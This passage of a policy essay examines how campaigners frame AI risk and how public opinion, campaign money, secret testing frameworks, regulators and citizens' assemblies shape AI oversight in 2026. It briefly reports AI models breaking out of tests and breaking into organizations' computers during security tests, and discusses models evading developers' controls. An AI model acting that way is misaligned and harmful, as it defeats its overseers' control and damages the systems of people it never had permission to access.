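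The two sides are arguing about different things. One has evidence about which messages get attention, and the other has a plausible worry, which no experiment has tested, about what that attention leads to. To test it, researchers could show people different messages and then ask them to choose between a bill that sets age limits and one that requires safety tests before release. If people who read about chatbots and children mostly chose the age limits, the worry would be justified.

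Campaigners can also mention both present and future dangers. The consultancy Engagious recorded people's reactions as they listened to messages about AI, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with men and women on both the left and the right. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to AI models that had broken out of tests, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can hold both worries at once. If campaigners also ask for a rule that would help with both, they give up less than they would with either of the other approaches.

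### What an honest message has to include

An effective message can still be wrong to send. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes ethical objections to deliberately frightening people to persuade them. Frightening people can be fair if their fear is roughly in proportion to the danger, as it is with a smoke alarm. It becomes a problem when a campaigner chooses the level of fear for its effect on the listener, regardless of the size of the danger.

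Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and honest campaigners have to admit this, though they may lose some support by doing so. In the petition experiment, a speech that described the future as uncertain made people slightly less willing to sign, but it also differed from the other speeches in what it promised. None of the AI studies above changed only the amount of doubt in a message, so nobody knows how much support campaigners lose by admitting uncertainty. Many people would find a 10% chance of catastrophe bad enough, and a campaigner who believes that figure should state it even if "AI will kill us all" would get more signatures.

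Campaigners should also admit when their forecasts fail. In the timelines experiment, some participants read in 2024 that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, and mass unemployment has not happened. Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner is as likely to be well informed as not, and expects his dated predictions to come true 80% of the time if he is and 20% if he isn't. After one failed prediction, her confidence that he is well informed falls from 50% to 20%, and after a second it falls to 6%. He would have lost much less of her confidence by giving a 20% chance of mass unemployment by 2026, since a well-informed person who gave that forecast would also expect mass unemployment not to happen by then.

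Forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Mentioning only the early alarms that proved false, or only the progress that came sooner than expected, would be misleading.

The hardest line to draw is between informing people and steering them. Informing people means giving them what they need to judge for themselves, including facts that might lead them to disagree. A campaigner can steer them using only true statements, by picking whichever ones get the desired reaction. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that a vivid story about a child's death makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and then recommend telling stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be". A more honest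 campaigner could tell the same story and add that such deaths appear to be rare.

AI makes it easier to steer readers. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that writes each reader a personal story about what a policy might do to them. In two experiments, these stories made distant risks feel closer than an ordinary written example did. The researchers warn that the system could do the same for a made-up risk. Some participants also became absorbed in the story's predicament and lost sight of the policy it was about, science funding. A campaigner can test a message by asking whether it would still work if readers knew why the campaigner chose it.

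### A message before and after

Here is an invented message of a familiar kind:

> AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. Your children will never grow up. The billionaires don't care and the politicians are asleep. Wake up, and share this before it's too late!

And here is a revision, for a state where legislators are about to vote on an imaginary bill:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most of the work people do. Families have sued over chatbots that they say encouraged their children to hurt themselves, though such cases appear to be rare. This summer, AI models broke into real organizations' computers during security tests. Some experts fear that stronger systems could escape our control and even kill everyone. Others think that very unlikely, and both sides have made forecasts that turned out wrong. On 12 March, the state senate votes on a bill that would require independent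 safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. Your senator is undecided. One call may not change her mind, but her office keeps count. Could you spend about three minutes calling this week?

A real campaign would have to check that the senator was undecided and that her office kept count. Otherwise the efficacy statement would be as dishonest as the date in the first version.

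| Change | Evidence | Tested or a guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives people an action and a reason to think it might work | Larger effects with efficacy statements (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Tested, mostly on health |
| Asks for one call, not a lasting commitment | Effect of 0.43 for one-time actions and 0.21 for repeated ones (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Compared across studies, mostly on health |
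| Tones down the fear | High fear did no better than moderate fear (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Tested, mostly on health |
| Starts with jobs and children | People found these themes most compelling (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Tested on AI, but not for action |
| Moves from present harms to future ones | Worked with left and right (Engagious) | Tested on AI, in focus groups |
| Keeps the danger of extinction | Did not consistently reduce concern about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi) | Tested on AI |
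| Asks for safety tests, which could cover both kinds of harm | None | Guess |
| Admits doubt and failed forecasts | None on whether it persuades | Guess, but honesty requires it |

Nobody has tested the revised message as a whole, and the changes might not work together. It is also four times as long as the first version, and some readers will stop before they reach the part about the senator. A campaign could compare the two versions by sending each to a random half of its mailing list, with the same request to call, and counting the calls. If 3% of people called after the first version and 4% after the second, the campaign would need about 5,300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

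## What a worried but inattentive public means for democratic oversight

Most people who worry about AI will never call a senator, however persuasive the appeal. Their opinions can still affect policy, because officials read polls and think about the next election. Political scientists have long studied how often public opinion affects policy on issues that decide few votes, and American AI policy in 2026 offers several chances to test their findings.

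### How opinion reaches policy when few people vote on it

In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. In his model,

R = P* − P,

where P* is how much of a policy people want, P is how much they are getting, and R is how much more they ask for. Suppose a bus driver thinks AI rules should be at 8 on a ten-point scale of strictness and that they are now at 2. She tells a pollster that she wants much stricter rules (R = 6). If Congress passes a law that brings the rules up to 7, she will sound nearly satisfied (R = 1), though she is as worried about AI as before. Wlezien found that after American defense spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further. With Stuart Soroka, he later found similar patterns in Britain and Canada, and found that governments responded to public demand mostly on prominent issues.

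So if demand for AI rules fell after Congress passed a law, that wouldn't show people had lost interest. But demand responds this way only if people notice what the government has done. If the bus driver believes the rules are at 2 whatever Congress does, legislators can't learn from her answers when they have gone far enough.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters cared about these rules, but company managers cared a great deal and usually got the ones they wanted. Legislators depended on the managers' expertise, and much of the bargaining took place in informal committees. Business loses some of this advantage when an issue becomes prominent, because politicians who side with business may then lose votes.

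Colorado's AI law is a fairly good example of quiet politics. In 2024, the state passed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Legislators tried to amend it in 2025, but the deal collapsed over objections from the technology industry and they delayed the law, as Kiowa County Press reported. The governor then assembled a working group, which met behind closed doors and agreed on a replacement in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). In May, weeks before the original law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one that concentrates on disclosure (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026)). The industry got much of what it wanted, but the agreement was still a compromise, since the working group also included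 civil rights and privacy experts and its decision was unanimous.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why policy sometimes changes quickly after years without change. A *policy window* opens, often briefly, when officials take a problem seriously, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political situation is favorable, all at the same time. Public opinion matters mainly through the political situation. For example, voters can change who controls Congress, even in an election that isn't about the problem.

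### A testing framework that the public can't read

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these actions and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

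Policy had moved in the direction most Americans say they want, since someone outside the companies was now holding back powerful models. It is much harder to show that public opinion caused the change. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, which left little time for public pressure to build for or against it, and the government might well have done the same if only a fifth of Americans had been worried about AI.

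The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it because the group wants to know what it contains, which companies take part and what law authorizes it. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and that this administration has used such power to play companies off against each other. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including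 the seven-page framework, for which it cited exemptions including those for classified information and internal deliberations.

Some secrecy may be justified, since a list of the weaknesses that testers look for would help an attacker, but that is a poor reason to withhold the legal basis or the names of the companies. The secrecy also prevents the feedback in Wlezien's thermostat model, in which the public adjusts its demands in response to what the government does. People who want stricter testing can't tell whether they have got it, so they can't know whether to ask for more.

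The episode also complicates Culpepper's account. Hardly anyone was paying attention in June, but Anthropic, a large and well-connected company, lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks. Low public attention leaves decisions to whoever already has power over them, which in this case was the executive branch.

### What the campaign money bought

Voters had more influence in the midterm elections, where the AI industry spent openly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant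 backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't share Leading the Future's views. Both leading candidates had evidently concluded that promising AI safety would help them, or at least not hurt them.

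The industry then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If they were right, public opinion affected the campaign before the November election by making the industry's open support a liability. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

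White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the money from cryptocurrency and AI groups went to losers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win Congress. That anger probably did help in some places. But most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported because they favored safeguards. This suggests that the losses reflected a bad election for Republicans generally more than voters' views on AI rules. Voters also ranked prices and the war well above AI.

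The pattern fits Culpepper's theory better than the June withdrawal does, since the industry's money was least effective where voters were attentive. Voters won't watch as closely when a member of Congress decides who should pay for a safety audit. The donors behind both networks will still be able to lobby on details like that in February, when few voters are following the bill.

### Amodei's proposals and the new Congress

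On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to ease the pace at which AI improves. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, recount that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right." In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments
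- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself
- government pacing of the most advanced systems

He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, which puts him close to the typical American, who would rather slow AI down than stop it. But his argument rests mainly on the dangers of AI, and he has warned about them since well before most voters had heard of them, so there is little reason to think the proposals were a response to polls.

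Public opinion has more to do with whether Congress takes up proposals for AI rules. In Kingdon's terms, the summer's break-ins gave officials a problem, Amodei's outline is one of several proposals, and the politics changed when Democrats won both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under Republicans and that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Voters elected those Democrats mostly for reasons other than AI, so votes cast over issues like the price of gasoline may have done more for AI legislation than marches in support of it.

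Congress may have less opportunity to regulate AI than it seems. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Which bills pass when a policy window opens also depends on who was drafting them while it was closed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later. The thermostat model partly supports that worry. A weak law with an impressive title could convince the bus driver that the rules had gone from 2 to 7 when they had only reached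 3, and she would stop asking for more. Anthropic answered that the bill contained sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Outside opinion did make a difference, but it came from a small number of people who follow AI bills closely, and they could object only because someone had leaked the text.

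### A comparison with Britain

Trump and campaign money may not fully explain the lack of an American law, since AI regulation also has gaps in Britain, where the government is less hostile to regulation and the law caps election spending. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a scathing report on British AI regulation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some harms from AI but no single body to coordinate them. It found that the government had focused on economic growth, though it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security.

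Britain's experience suggests that an inattentive public can get weak oversight even without a president or a super PAC blocking regulation. But evidence from one country can't establish what causes slow regulation, and the committee was more concerned with discrimination and privacy than with loss of control. The committee also has a modest advantage over a poll, because the government has to reply to its report within two months whether or not voters are interested.

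### Whether a majority in a poll is a mandate

People who want stricter rules often argue that the public has already decided. In September 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation, polled 1,018 likely voters about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. It worked with an economist who opposed the bill, so loaded wording is less likely. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* argues that politicians who want to represent Americans effectively "must act aggressively" to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month, and evidence that the veto hurt him is hard to find.

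The case for a mandate doesn't require AI to decide anyone's vote. Hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on how often inspectors should visit slaughterhouses, but a government that abolished the inspections could not justify that by citing the issue's low ranking in polls. If only issues that decide elections counted, officials could ignore the public on nearly everything they do. Support for AI safety standards is also broad, crosses party lines and has lasted through several years of polling.

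The opposing argument starts with the finding that many people form their opinions about AI while answering survey questions. Even a firm opinion can be too general to guide a legislator. A large majority supports independent safety standards, but a senator can't infer from that whether to vote for the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, and the sponsors of both can cite the same poll. The few people who would lose their jobs or investments under a law may also care about it far more than the majority who mildly approve.

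Some people think urgency justifies acting before the public is informed and engaged. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that AI could go from a toy to something like a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act, though he grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow. If the danger might arrive before the next election, waiting for the public could mean never acting. But anyone can plead urgency, and an official who wants no rules can say that the race with China is too urgent for Congress to debate them.

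I think it would be unfair to dismiss the majorities. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of voters oppose building superintelligent AI, and a government that helped companies build it as fast as possible would need a better defense than public inattention. But the majorities give officials only a goal, outside control over the most powerful systems, and officials must still justify how they pursue it. When the matter is urgent, they can be excused for acting before a debate, but they still owe the public one afterward. Congress could let officials block a model immediately, with the order expiring after 90 days unless they published their reasons and Congress renewed it. The Commerce Department's 19-day intervention would have fit within that limit.

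### Oversight that works when few people are watching

The strongest reason to have a standing regulator is that its staff go on checking companies after the public has lost interest. Working without public attention also exposes the regulator to quiet politics. The people who call it every week mostly work for the companies it regulates, and some of its staff will hope to work there too. A fixed budget, a ban on moving straight into the industry and a right for outside groups to challenge decisions in court would all help. The way evaluators are paid matters too. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who hopes to be hired again might still hesitate to fail a client. Having the regulator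 choose the evaluator and charge the company would remove most of that temptation.

Disclosure requirements can work with very few people paying attention. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress seldom patrols agencies for problems and relies instead on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from groups that are watching. If companies had to publish their risk assessments, a dozen researchers could read them and alert reporters, and most Americans wouldn't need to follow the issue. The leaked Anthropic bill set off an alarm of this kind. Protect Democracy is trying to do the same for the testing framework, but it can't warn people about the contents of seven pages it hasn't seen. Disclosure is weakest when nobody has the power to act on what it reveals, which is a reasonable worry about Colorado's new law.

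Triggers fixed in advance deal most directly with fading attention, because legislators set them while the public is alarmed and they still apply even if the alarm has faded by then. Anthropic's draft includes one. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

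A trigger can fail because of its wording. If evaluators thought a model had a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 100, twice the threshold, but a court might decide that a 1% chance isn't "imminent" and let the release go ahead. Because the draft says when the government *may* act, it would also limit the government's options in cases that nobody had foreseen. A safer design would make some action automatic above the threshold and let officials act below it if they gave their reasons.

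### Asking a random sample to think it over

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and it is troubling if that is mostly the companies it will apply to. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are another way to choose it. Organizers select people to resemble the population, give them balanced information and let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, told democracy.community that it overcomes "rational ignorance". A nurse has little reason to spend ten hours studying an AI bill before an election, because her vote is one among millions. She has more reason to study it for a discussion in a group of ten, where the other nine will hear her views.

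Random selection matters because the people who volunteer for consultations are seldom inattentive. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation about AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the most popular themes as holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. Most Californians may share these priorities, but the consultation mainly heard from people who already cared enough to take part.

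Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran one of the largest deliberative polls on AI, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people took the same surveys without the discussion. Arnesen, Tai and Serban analyzed the poll by demographic group in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* and note that deliberation can make people more optimistic about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes another controlled experiment, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular uses. Campaigners who expect an assembly to demand a halt could be disappointed, though neither event was about extinction, and people might well react differently to that subject.

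The results of the four-country poll could guide Meta's products, but there was no process for turning them into law. Deliberation on Colorado's AI law had the same weakness. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed its proposals in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. That same month, the governor assembled his closed-door working group. The group's plan went to the legislature, but nobody was obliged to answer the deliberators. The Colorado sample was also too small to measure state opinion precisely, with a margin of error of nearly 14 points.

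Taiwan came closer to connecting public deliberation with lawmaking. In March 2024, its digital ministry, then headed by Audrey Tang, convened about 450 people online to discuss how to protect the public from false information, including scam advertisements made with AI. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made platforms verify their advertisers. The public was already angry about the scams, so the law might have passed anyway, but the ministry that organized the deliberation could also propose legislation.

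Landemore and Tang now want a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of advanced AI. They think the race resembles a *stag hunt*, in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a country, racing is worth 4 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. The country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same, so more trust in the rival can change its decision. They hope an assembly would be a witness all sides could believe. I doubt that a random sample of humanity could verify what is happening inside a Chinese or American data center, which is a job for inspectors. Beijing would also have to let its citizens speak freely.

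A citizens' assembly seems better suited to questions of value, such as how many deaths a model would have to risk causing before the government must block it. Technical expertise can't settle that question. A legislature could put it to a few hundred randomly selected people and commit beforehand to holding a public vote on their answer within 90 days.
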